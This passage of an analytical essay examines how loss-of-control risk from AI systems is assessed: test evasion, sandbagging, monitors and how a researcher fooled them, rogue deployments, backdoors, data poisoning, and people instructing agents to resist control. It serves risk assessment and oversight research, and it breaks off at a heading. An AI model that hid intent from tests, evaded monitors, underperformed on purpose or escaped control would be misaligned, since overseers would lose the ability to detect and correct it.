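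Instances that share a goal might also coordinate without exchanging messages, but this is difficult. If the best strategy is to act in one run out of a million, rarely enough to escape testing, each instance needs some way of choosing at random, because identical instances in similar situations tend to decide alike. Anthropic tested whether its models could take a specified harmless action at a specified low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do so when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random identification code. In more realistic settings, every model's rate fell to zero. The models tended to reconsider whenever their own method selected the action. Anthropic could not entirely exclude deliberate underperformance, but thought it unlikely.

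### From one model to every developer

A government has to worry about all the models in the world. Suppose there are twenty training lineages (families of models that different developers have built with their own data and methods), each with a 5% chance of being pervasively misaligned. If the lineages are independent, the government faces a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance that at least one is misaligned, even though each developer could truthfully report a risk of 5%.

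Developers are less independent than that. They train on much of the same internet text, hire from one another and copy methods that work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a method they all use is flawed, and that a flawed method gives each lineage a 25% chance of misalignment while a sound one gives none. Each lineage still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is misaligned falls to 20%. When the method is flawed, about five lineages would be misaligned together. If the lineages were always all aligned or all misaligned, the chance of at least one being misaligned would be 5%.

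Successive models from one developer are even less independent of each other. Anthropic began training Mythos Preview's behaviour on written reasoning from earlier Claude models, so a new release is only partly independent of earlier ones. Good dispositions could carry over as well as bad ones.

Twenty lineages is a small number, even if they are fully independent. If each had a 5% chance of being misaligned, it would take about 90 lineages to reach a 99% chance that at least one was. If each had a 1% chance, twenty lineages would give only an 18% chance. The world as a whole is therefore somewhere between the single model and the human population. A misaligned lineage would also need enough capability and opportunity to cause loss of control, and the weakest of the twenty might have neither.

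### Judging the intentions of a single state

Western intelligence analysts could not use a population argument during the Cold War, because a Soviet attack would have depended on a decision by a few leaders in Moscow.

On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence community issued a secret estimate called *The Military Buildup in Cuba*. It said the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by basing nuclear missiles on the island, but was unlikely to do so because this would not fit its behaviour so far. Less than four weeks later, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, defended its reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that the analysts had not believed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could make such a mistake.

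The *Sabotage Risk Report* includes an argument of the same form. Earlier Claude models had been widely used without signs of coherent misaligned goals, and Opus 4.6 resembled them, so it probably had no such goals either. Anthropic says the argument works only when the earlier model was trained similarly and is not dramatically less capable. The Cuban case supports that caution. Past conduct is decent evidence about a single actor until its opportunities change, and a more capable model has opportunities that its predecessors lacked.

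Cold War governments did have a population problem lower down the chain of command, where any one of the many officers who handled nuclear weapons might have started a war by acting without orders. The United States fitted weapons with coded locks and required two people to act together, rather than trying to predict which officer would do this. Developers can similarly have one AI instance check another, and Anthropic notes that models which misbehave only rarely can help to supervise others, provided their failures are independent. If an agent misbehaves in one run in a thousand and its supervisor misses one case in a thousand, harm gets through once in a million runs when the failures are independent, but once in a thousand when both are instances of the same model and the same document triggers both failures.

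## What an assessor has to show when harmful intent is uncertain

Good supervision lowers only one part of the risk. The expected harm from any particular route to loss of control, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers, is the product of four terms:

Expected harm = P(intent) × P(able, given intent) × P(not stopped, given both) × harm if it succeeds

Suppose an assessor estimates a 2% chance that a model has harmful intent, a 10% chance that it could copy itself, a 30% chance that nobody would stop it in time, and $10 billion in damage if it escaped. The chance of a successful escape is then 0.06%, and the expected harm is $6 million. The simpler formula for loss of control combined ability and safeguards into a single chance of success, but the assessor needs to estimate them separately because different evidence bears on each.

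Each term is conditional on the earlier ones, so the chance of not being stopped is the chance that safeguards fail against a model that is trying to evade them and has the skill to do so. Safeguards that catch nearly every model that crosses a boundary by accident might do much worse against such a model.

Anthropic (2025) sorted its evidence in a similar way in its pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4. For each route to catastrophe, it stated how much reassurance came from the model's general capabilities, the model's goals and propensities, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and anything specific to that route. The whole product is small if any one term is very small, so an assessor has some choice about which term to argue is small.

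### When the model is capable enough

An inability argument puts P(able) close to zero, so the model's intent hardly matters and the argument works for loss of control as well as for misuse. Some tests can support both cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's abilities to persuade people and to replicate itself are also relevant to misuse.

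The two assessments can still have different results. A model might be too unreliable to carry out a long plan alone, yet help a person who corrects its mistakes. Another might teach a skilled hacker nothing new, yet be able to do great damage with the access its developer has given it.

Inability arguments also depend on the model doing its best in the tests. If it deliberately underperformed, these arguments would fail for both misuse and loss of control. So even an assessor of misuse needs to know something about the model's intent.

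Once a model is clearly capable, the arguments separate. In misuse, somebody almost certainly has the intent and the AI system supplies the ability, so the developer has to show that its safeguards work. In loss of control, the developer can rely on safeguards, on evidence that the model has no harmful intent, or on some of each. Suppose a developer wants the chance of a successful attack to stay below 1 in 1,000 and treats all human attackers as a single determined one:

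| Chance of harmful intent | Highest acceptable chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| Practically 100% (misuse) | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

In the bottom row of the table, the developer needs no safeguards. This makes evidence about intent valuable, but it also gives the developer an incentive to interpret that evidence too favorably. A developer who lowers its estimate from 10% to 2% can accept safeguards that fail five times as often. If 10% was the better estimate, the risk is then five times what the developer meant to allow.

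### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of harmful intent, and an alignment test flags 80% of models with harmful intent and no harmless ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have harmful intent, and 20 of those would pass. All 900 harmless models would pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 920 chance of harmful intent, or about 2%.

Now suppose that models with harmful intent often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them. This time 80 of the 100 would pass, and a clean result leaves an 80 in 980 chance, or about 8%. The test report would look the same in both cases, but in the second it has hardly moved the assessor from the original 10%. In general:

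P(intent, given a clean test) = P(intent) × miss rate ÷ [P(intent) × miss rate + P(no intent)]

Real tests also raise false alarms. If the test flagged 5% of harmless models, a clean result would mean almost the same as before, but an alarm would no longer prove harmful intent. A model flagged by the better test would have a 64% chance of harmful intent, and a model flagged by the worse one only 31%.

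Running more tests helps if they fail independently. Three clean results from different tests, each with an 80% catch rate, would lower the chance of harmful intent to below 0.1%. But if a model passes because it can recognize a test, the same skill may get it through every test, and a hundred more clean results would then add almost no evidence that its intent is harmless.

An assessor may not know which sort of test it is. If half of the models with harmful intent were good at hiding it (caught 20% of the time) and half were bad at it (caught 80% of the time), a model that passed would still have about a 5% chance of harmful intent. Four out of five of the harmful models that passed would be good hiders. These are the models most likely to evade later monitoring, so an assessor who estimated the safeguards' success rate from ordinary misbehaviour would overestimate it.

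Catch rates are hard to measure because measuring them requires models already known to have harmful intent. Researchers mostly have to create these models, and a model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that acquired a harmful goal without anybody noticing.

A model's capability affects whether it can carry out a harmful plan, whether it can get past safeguards, and how informative a clean test is. For example, a weaker model might have a 10% chance of being able to carry out the plan and a 10% chance of getting past safeguards, while a stronger model has a 50% chance of each. If the test catches 80% of the weaker models with harmful intent but only 20% of the stronger ones, the chance of a successful attack after a clean test rises from about 0.02% to about 2%, a factor of roughly 94. Ability and evasion account for a factor of 25, and the remaining factor of about 4 comes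 from the test missing more of the models with harmful intent.

The misuse argument has no equivalent of that last factor, because a more capable chatbot can help terrorists more but doesn't make their existence less certain.

### Assuming harmful intent

When evidence about intent is unreliable, the assessor can instead assume harmful intent, setting P(intent) to 1 as an evaluator of misuse does, and test what would happen next.

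Shah and colleagues' idea of treating the AI system as an untrusted insider follows ordinary security practice. A bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without accusing any of its staff. It does so because it cannot reliably tell which employee would steal, and finding out afterwards would be expensive. This reasoning suits AI systems even better, because a developer may know less about a new model's motives than a bank knows about a clerk's. Safeguards that stop a hostile model should also stop many reckless ones, and they still work if the alignment tests turn out to be worthless.

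METR used this approach to test the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents for severe misbehaviour. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misaligned AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

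The inference seems to depend on a model's written reasoning being about as revealing as a person's private notes, which it probably often is. But Claude Mythos 5's explanations made one of Anthropic's monitors much less likely to flag its actions, so a model's reasoning can also mislead the reader.

Results from tests that assume harmful intent are conditional on that intent. If testers get past the safeguards in three out of ten attempts, they have shown that the safeguards fail about 30% of the time against an attacker of their skill. If there is a 2% chance that the model has harmful intent, the chance of a successful attack is 0.6%, and if there is an 8% chance, it is 2.4%. Reporting the 30% as the risk of losing control would overstate that risk by a factor of 50 at the 2% figure.

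A good result is more useful because it limits the risk whatever the model's intent. If safeguards fail less than 0.1% of the time against a hostile and capable model, the chance of a successful attack is below 0.1% even if the model is certain to be hostile. Such a low failure rate is hard to establish. Being 95% confident of it would take about 3,000 attempts without a safeguard failure, too many for an expert who spends weeks on each one. The limit also applies only to attackers no better than the testers. Once models surpass the people who stand in for them, developers will need other models to play the attacker, and a misaligned one might deliberately underperform.

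Assuming harmful intent also has drawbacks. Two equally capable models, one well behaved and one that regularly ignores instructions, would get the same assessment, so the developer would have no reason to prefer the first. Restrictions strict enough for a hostile model may also slow down a lot of useful work by models that aren't hostile. To judge whether the restrictions are justified, an assessor has to estimate how likely the model is to be hostile.

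### Estimating harmful intent

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report attempts this. Its section on misalignment mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that the company calls Model 2. Anthropic separates misalignment that it already knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the unknown kind into pervasive and context-dependent forms. It deals separately with misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers. For the rest, its main claims are:

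| Misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm without safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No claim that it is low | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low | Likely |

Known misalignment resembles misuse in that its existence is not in question, so the assessor turns to how much harm it could do and whether anything would stop it. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but believes that they were trying too hard to finish their tasks and that the results fell well short of catastrophe.

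The case against pervasive misalignment depends far more on its being unlikely. Anthropic does not claim that the harm would be small, and it is only moderately confident that its safeguards would cope. If the company is wrong that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", the rest of the argument gives limited assurance.

Four lines of evidence support that judgement. Earlier Anthropic models were similar and showed no such misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle, which suggests that an accidental case would be noticeable too. Anthropic also examined the training that produced the new models and ran an alignment assessment on them. Anthropic thinks that each line of evidence alone makes severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

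Combining the four lines of evidence adds less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. If the chance of harmful intent again starts at 10%, and each line of evidence independently exposes half of misaligned models, only one misaligned model in sixteen gets past all four, and the chance falls to about 0.7%. If a fifth of misaligned models could hide from all four, and the rest were exposed at the same rate as before, the chance would fall only to 2.7%.

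Anthropic's first claim in this part of the report is therefore that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit what they do. A long record without signs of misconduct is good evidence if the model cannot hide misconduct, but much weaker evidence if it can.

The estimate of intent therefore depends on an argument that the model is unable to hide harmful intent, rather than unable to cause harm. This argument is sensible for a model that is bad at hiding, but it will get weaker with each generation that is better at it, even if the models' goals never change. A model with something to hide might also deliberately do badly on tests of covert capabilities. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often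 than it believes, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude's approval would be weak evidence, and its criticism more credible, because a model with harmful intent would have reason to approve.

#### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model on 24 July 2026, still described the company's most capable generally available model as posing very low alignment risk. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three intrusions by its models. Its August report, which The Next Web dates to 14 August, raised its rating of the risk to low. Anthropic explained in a later system card that the change reflects "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

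The models did not change in those three weeks, but people learned more about them. A probability that describes an assessor's uncertainty about a fact would be expected to change with such knowledge. A misuse rating could also change suddenly, but typically because new tests showed that a model was more helpful to attackers than anyone had realised, or because a safeguard had failed.

The incidents were warning signs, but ambiguous ones, because recklessness explained them better than a wish to do harm. They also showed that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed in the company's transcripts for months. One of the intrusions dated from January. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence, both for the years before the incidents and for the months after them.

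A reader cannot tell from the words "very low" and "low" whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or rose tenfold. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on safeguards. But a precise figure would have overstated how well anyone understands these models, and Anthropic did at least change its rating in the right direction.

#### METR's reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an external review of Anthropic's February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. One concern was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR's confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

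That was a fair argument against a model that misbehaves openly and often, but a weak one against a model waiting for a better opportunity.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report for METR. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

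Agreement on the rating therefore supports Anthropic's argument less than it might appear to. Reviewers who accept the rating but doubt the method presumably have other reasons for accepting it, such as their own view of what current models can do. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete. thezvi had a similar reservation, and found the report moderately reassuring assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect later reviews to take place on different terms.

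Outsiders can assess a model's capabilities more easily than its intent. Anyone with access to a model can test how well it finds software flaws, but claims about its intent rest largely on training records, internal transcripts and experiments that only the developer can run.

### Measuring what models do

Assessors can also set aside a model's intent and examine its behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, organises its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that AI agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether the attempts could succeed despite safeguards. These correspond closely to the first three terms of the formula, but motive here is a matter of behaviour, so a reckless agent that would break a rule to finish its work has a motive.

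Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models as of February and March 2026, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Each also shared private information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

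METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust, meaning able to withstand serious efforts to find them and shut them down. The second conclusion is reassuring, but it is an inability argument. METR did not claim that the agents would never try to make robust deployments, and it expected them to become substantially better at doing so within months.

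In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents knowingly broke rules together, which supports METR's judgement about motive. The attack would have undermined an assessment that relied on agents being unwilling to attempt such things. It was not quite a rogue deployment, though, because OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running.

METR acknowledges that the pilot had weaknesses. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its private information, and nobody outside would have known. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details. METR held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, partly to preserve its working relationships. The published evidence may therefore look somewhat better than the full evidence would. But unlike Anthropic in October, the companies had no right to approve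 the report itself.

#### A score for loss of control

METR's verdict was a judgement by experts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to replace judgement with a number. Their score, published in November 2026, multiplies three measurements:

Loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

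The assessment divided misaligned motive, capability and monitoring evasion into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 sets of tasks, mostly existing benchmarks. Misaligned motive covers five tendencies: exploring beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, seeking power, favouring AI interests over human ones, and telling people what they want to hear, which would not normally count as harmful intent. Capability covers working autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Monitoring evasion ranges from recognising the situation to deception and interfering with controls.

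To test whether the score predicts anything, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, for 400 cases. In some scenarios, a model could undermine rival AI agents. In others, it could pursue a hidden goal while appearing to comply, or work with other AI systems to get around a restriction. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the risky objective and a second AI system that reviewed the record afterwards did not detect this.

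The score is much better at ranking models by average failure rate than at predicting where a given model will fail. Across 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual pairs of model and scenario, it was 0.57. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in models' averages and 32% of the variation in how they do in particular scenarios.

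The ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 13 models. The usual 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even the most capable of the 13, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were well behind the strongest models by the time the study appeared.

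Some of the comparisons are still informative. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed considerably more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. Among the Qwen models, versions that reasoned before answering were more capable and also scored higher on misaligned motive. An assessment based on capability alone would have missed both results. If the Qwen result holds for other models, greater capability could make harmful intent both more likely and harder to detect.

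### Whether simulated failures validate the score

The score correlates with failures in simulations that were designed around it, so the correlation isn't independent confirmation. Each scenario combines one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion, taken from the same list of 13. A model that scores high for power-seeking, hacking and deception then faces a scenario that calls for all three, so it would be surprising if the two measurements were unrelated. The study shows that short, cheap tests can predict behaviour in longer, more complicated ones, but not that either predicts what a model would do with a real chance to escape human control.

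Multiplying the scores can make a model look safer because it is good at deceiving its testers. A model that scores 0.5 for motive and 0.8 each for capability and evasion has an overall score of 0.32. If it recognised the motive tests and behaved well in them, its motive score might fall to 0.05 and its overall score to 0.032, making it appear ten times safer. An assessor can partly guard against this by looking at the scores separately and placing less trust in a low motive score when the evasion score is high.

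Uuk and colleagues found the same gap between tests and reality in a wider body of evidence. They reviewed 19 studies of AI systems, covering eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated each study on whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the full range of the property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. None rated highly for carrying over to real use.

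They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the strength of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or reproducing a familiar pattern in an artificial setting. The evidence leaned slightly against current models having situational awareness. That would have helped testers, but the studies covered models only up to mid-2025, and Claude models have since recognised simulated exercises as fake.

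Uuk and colleagues think it may be impossible to responsibly obtain realistic evidence about a model's most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should let a model escape to test whether it would. Proxy tasks work better for biological misuse than for loss of control, because a person who can grow a harmless virus has many of the skills needed to grow a dangerous one. But if a model can tell that an opportunity to escape is fake, turning it down doesn't show that the model would turn down a real one.

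Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI must nevertheless evaluate how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. The Code lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate, and its safety and security chapter treats both propensities and capabilities as possible sources of systemic risk. A developer following the Code therefore could not simply assume that a capable model has good intentions. But requiring developers to evaluate propensities does not make the available tests more realistic.

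Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may always look less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even when it is just as dangerous, and they advise regulators not to hold every risk to the same standard of evidence. This is sensible advice for deciding which dangers to investigate and prepare for, but it would be a poor reason to accept a developer's simulations that found no problems as proof that a highly capable model can be trusted with weaker safeguards.

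## Cases in which a person gives the AI its harmful goal

A person can also give an AI system a harmful goal, by instructing it to escape human control, retraining a model whose weights are public, or planting a hidden goal in a model while a developer is training it. The outcome would still be loss of control, with the AI system as the threat actor. But the intent would start with a person, so an assessor may be able to assume that intent, as in misuse.

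The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them properly, from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. Active loss of control can be intentional, meaning that somebody designed or instructed the systems to undermine control, or unintentional. Researchers had mostly studied the unintentional kind, and the experts found little work on safeguards against the intentional kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the distinction but gives intentional cases a single paragraph before turning to misalignment, which it calls a more common concern.

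### Motives and numbers

Malice is only one possible motive. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also lists a wish to protect an AI system from outside interference, and the ethical view that humanity should hand control to superior AI systems. It quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning as saying that "we should not resist succession". The 2026 edition adds that people who become emotionally attached to AI systems may want to free them from restrictions.

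Most people with such views will never act on them. But an assessor who counted only would-be murderers would miss anyone who released an AI system out of kindness or principle. Neither edition estimates how common these motives are, and how much that matters depends on how many people could act on them. The numbers below are invented to show the effect:

| Who could try | Chance that each would | Chance of at least one attempt |
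|---|---|---|
| 1 million people able to retrain an open model | 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% |
| 300 employees able to alter a developer's training | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |
| The same 300 employees | 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 5 foreign intelligence services | 1 in 5 | 67% |

A motive that is almost certain to be found among a million people would probably be absent among 300 employees. About 1 in 100 employees would have to be willing for the chance of an attempt to reach 95%.

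The largest group consists of people who use AI systems over the internet. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a billion users would include 10,000 willing to give the instruction. Refusals would not stop all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition in which more than 60,000 attacks succeeded against the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. The developer can still cut off an agent that it catches trying to escape, because the model runs on servers that the developer controls or rents, unless the agent has already copied the weights elsewhere.

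At least one person has told an AI system to destroy humanity. In April 2023 an anonymous developer launched ChaosGPT, an agent whose other goals included establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The developer built it with AutoGPT, an early program that made a language model work through a task by itself. ChaosGPT did no serious damage. AutoGPT relied on OpenAI's hosted models rather than open weights, so OpenAI could have cut off access.

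The developer may have meant ChaosGPT as a joke or a demonstration. If so, it is poor evidence that people are willing to spend months on releasing a dangerous AI system. But a sufficiently capable system that followed the instruction literally would be dangerous whatever the developer intended. When harmful instructions take only an afternoon to write, an assessor therefore has to count curious and reckless people, as well as malicious ones, among those who might give them.

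### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer close a user's account, monitor what the user does or withdraw the model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers have added safeguards against cyber and biological misuse to their most capable closed models, but nobody can effectively safeguard open-weight models in the same way. The paper estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

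The population argument is strongest here. The relevant population is everyone with the hardware and skill to run such a model, and it grows as hardware gets cheaper and software gets easier to use. Attempts also accumulate over time, because published weights stay available. If attempts were independent and occurred at a steady average rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of at least one would be 26% in the first year and 95% over ten years. Anyone who failed could also try again with the next model.

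People are already giving AI agents a lot of independence, though generally not harmful goals. The Singapore Consensus cites the projects Conway and Moltbook as examples of how autonomously agents can operate, with some earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems could soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". These projects make it hard to argue that people will refrain from releasing agents that nobody closely supervises, although they do not prove that anyone will release one with a harmful goal.

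Keeping a model's weights private limits the number of people with access only until the weights are leaked or stolen. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating on the public internet. A closely guarded commercial model would be harder to leak, but a single theft could have the same effect as publishing the weights.

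Defenders could use the best closed models, which are ahead of open models, to stop attacks and find weaknesses before open models can exploit them. This is a reasonable argument for worrying less about open models, but the lead may be modest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, an open model 3 months behind the best closed model could handle tasks about three quarters as long, and one 12 months behind could handle tasks about 30% as long. Defenders would also have to repair many systems before open models caught up, while an escaping agent might need only a few unrepaired ones.

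For open models, an assessor should assume that once a model looks capable of escaping human control, somebody will try to give it a harmful goal. Waiting for evidence of a particular culprit would waste months that defenders could use to prepare. As with any other form of misuse, the assessor still has to estimate how many people will try, how skilled they will be and how often they will succeed.

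### A hidden goal in a developer's own model

Far fewer people could plant a goal in a model during a developer's training than could retrain an open model, but one success could affect every customer. Retraining an open model changes only that copy and any copies made from it. A goal planted during a developer's training could be present in millions of instances that the developer vouches for.

Anthropic distinguishes "engineered" misalignment from misalignment that emerges naturally. In thezvi's paraphrase of the definition, misalignment is engineered if a human or an AI system causes it on purpose, including by data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from). In less than a page of its 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that this risk is low, and it therefore limits the rest of its misalignment analysis to the natural kind.

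*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the argument as two claims. The first is that it would be difficult to insert a capable backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) without Anthropic noticing. The second is that people act in their own interest, so anyone being motivated to engineer misalignment that causes a catastrophe is unlikely. The post calls the argument unsatisfying. thezvi guesses that the conclusion is right but does not find it obvious.

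#### Difficulty

Giving a model a goal of one's choosing is difficult, at least when the goal is broad and well hidden. Even with full access to the training process, Anthropic's researchers struggled to give a model a coherent goal that it would not readily reveal. An outsider, or an employee working in secret, would have less freedom to experiment. Someone who retrains an open model faces an easier task, because there is no developer to hide from.

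A narrower backdoor might be easier to hide. In February 2026, in a passage that the Indian broadcaster NDTV quoted, Anthropic wrote that it expected backdoors produced by intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". This is compatible with the August argument, since a backdoor could be both hard to detect and too limited to cause a catastrophe. But if backdoors are hard to detect, clean test results are weak evidence that nobody has planted one, so Anthropic has to rely more on preventing people from tampering with the training.

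thezvi suspects that the claim about difficulty is wrong, but declined to discuss the details in public. That may be responsible, but it gives readers no way to judge the objection.

#### Motive

Self-interest explains why most people would not engineer a catastrophe. The population argument is about the rare people who would, such as those in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. A claim about what most people want gives almost no reassurance about a population of billions, but it gives quite a lot about a few hundred employees whom a company has interviewed and monitors at work.

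People can also plant a hidden goal out of self-interest. thezvi points out that someone who engineers misalignment intends the flaw, but not necessarily everything that follows from it. They could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much greater harm by accident. For example, an employee might secretly train a model to favour one company in its advice in order to make money, and the model might also learn, without the employee intending it, to conceal things from its developer whenever that was useful.

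Anthropic's argument about motive covers only people who want the catastrophe itself. Others might give an AI a harmful goal because they want secrets, profit, or influence over a model that governments and companies rely on. These motives are far more common than a wish to end civilisation, though only some of the resulting flaws in the model would lead to catastrophe.

#### Who counts as having access

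Outside attackers could also give the AI a harmful goal. An intelligence service could recruit an employee, break into the developer's systems or get one of its own people hired. Few services are capable of this, but the chance that any one of them would want hidden influence over a rival country's AI systems is not tiny. Because there are so few, the law of large numbers is little help, and the assessor has to judge each service's policy, much as American analysts had to judge Moscow's in 1962.

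Data poisoning could enlarge the group much more. Developers train models on text from the internet, and anyone can publish text. If publishing were enough to plant a dangerous goal, billions of people would have access, and Anthropic's argument about motive would fail. thezvi notes that people already try to influence AI systems through what they put online, but doubts that ordinary propaganda should count as engineering. Attempts to tamper with a model can therefore be common even if few people are able to give it a hidden goal that it pursues capably.

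The conclusion therefore depends on how many people can shape a model's goals without the developer stopping them. If only a few hundred vetted employees can do this, Anthropic can reasonably argue that a willing saboteur is unlikely. If every competent state service can, the company should assume that somebody will try, and concentrate on whether the attempt would work. If anyone who can write a web page can do it, that group almost certainly includes somebody with the worst possible motives. The argument, as summarised, emphasises difficulty and motive but does not estimate how many people have this ability.

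Anthropic seems to take seriously the threat from insiders and from the world's best-resourced attackers. According to thezvi, it plans to keep comprehensive records of all critical AI development, use AI systems to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, and pursue ambitious projects to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic intends to complete these measures by the time its models reach a threshold for automating AI research, so the plans are not evidence that today's models are safe from such attackers.

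The insider might also be an AI system. In two of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report, a model leaves backdoors in code to help later misaligned models, or poisons later models' training data. No human supplies the intent in these cases. Whether the first model would do this is as uncertain as any other question about an AI system's goals, but if it did, it would be giving the next model a harmful goal deliberately.

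### From a harmful instruction to loss of control

Once an assessor assumes that somebody will try, several things still have to happen before control is lost:

P(loss of control, given an attempt) = P(the AI complies) × P(it keeps the goal) × P(it survives efforts to stop it)

If these factors were 50%, 10% and 1%, one attempt in 2,000 would succeed. A thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. But attempts with the same model are not fully independent, because they share its weaknesses. For example, if no copy of the model can stay hidden for long, all thousand attempts may fail.

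#### Whether the AI complies

A hosted model may refuse a harmful request, and its developer can improve the refusals after each attack. With open weights, a person can try different models, or retrain one, until a model complies. For open models, an assessor should therefore put the probability that the person gets a model to comply close to 1, at least when the person is skilled and persistent.

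An AI system can follow a harmful instruction without escaping control. An agent that hacks a bank on a criminal's orders is under the criminal's control, and the criminal can call it off. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes a more extreme instruction, in which a person tells the AI system to resist interference and ignore later requests. If the system follows that instruction, the misuse becomes a loss of control.

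For a person to cause a loss of control by giving an AI a harmful goal, the AI has to accept that first instruction and then reject every later one, including a plea from the same person. A model trained to follow its user's latest wishes might stop when asked. The assessor can assume that the person wants to give up control, but must still find out whether the model would take it.

#### Whether it keeps the goal

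Instructions can become less effective as a task goes on, as reminders about scope did with Claude Mythos 5. A harmful instruction might lose its effect in the same way. If an agent had a 1% chance each day of abandoning its goal, it would have a 37% chance of still pursuing it after 100 days and less than a 3% chance after a year.

Copying could offset this, because copies that kept the goal of spreading would make more copies, while those that lost it would stop. Retraining might also give a model a more durable goal than an instruction can, since the goal would no longer depend on text the model read weeks earlier. Even so, people who try to give a model a harmful goal may, as Anthropic did with one of its research models, get one that misbehaves inconsistently instead of one that pursues the goal persistently.

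#### Whether it survives

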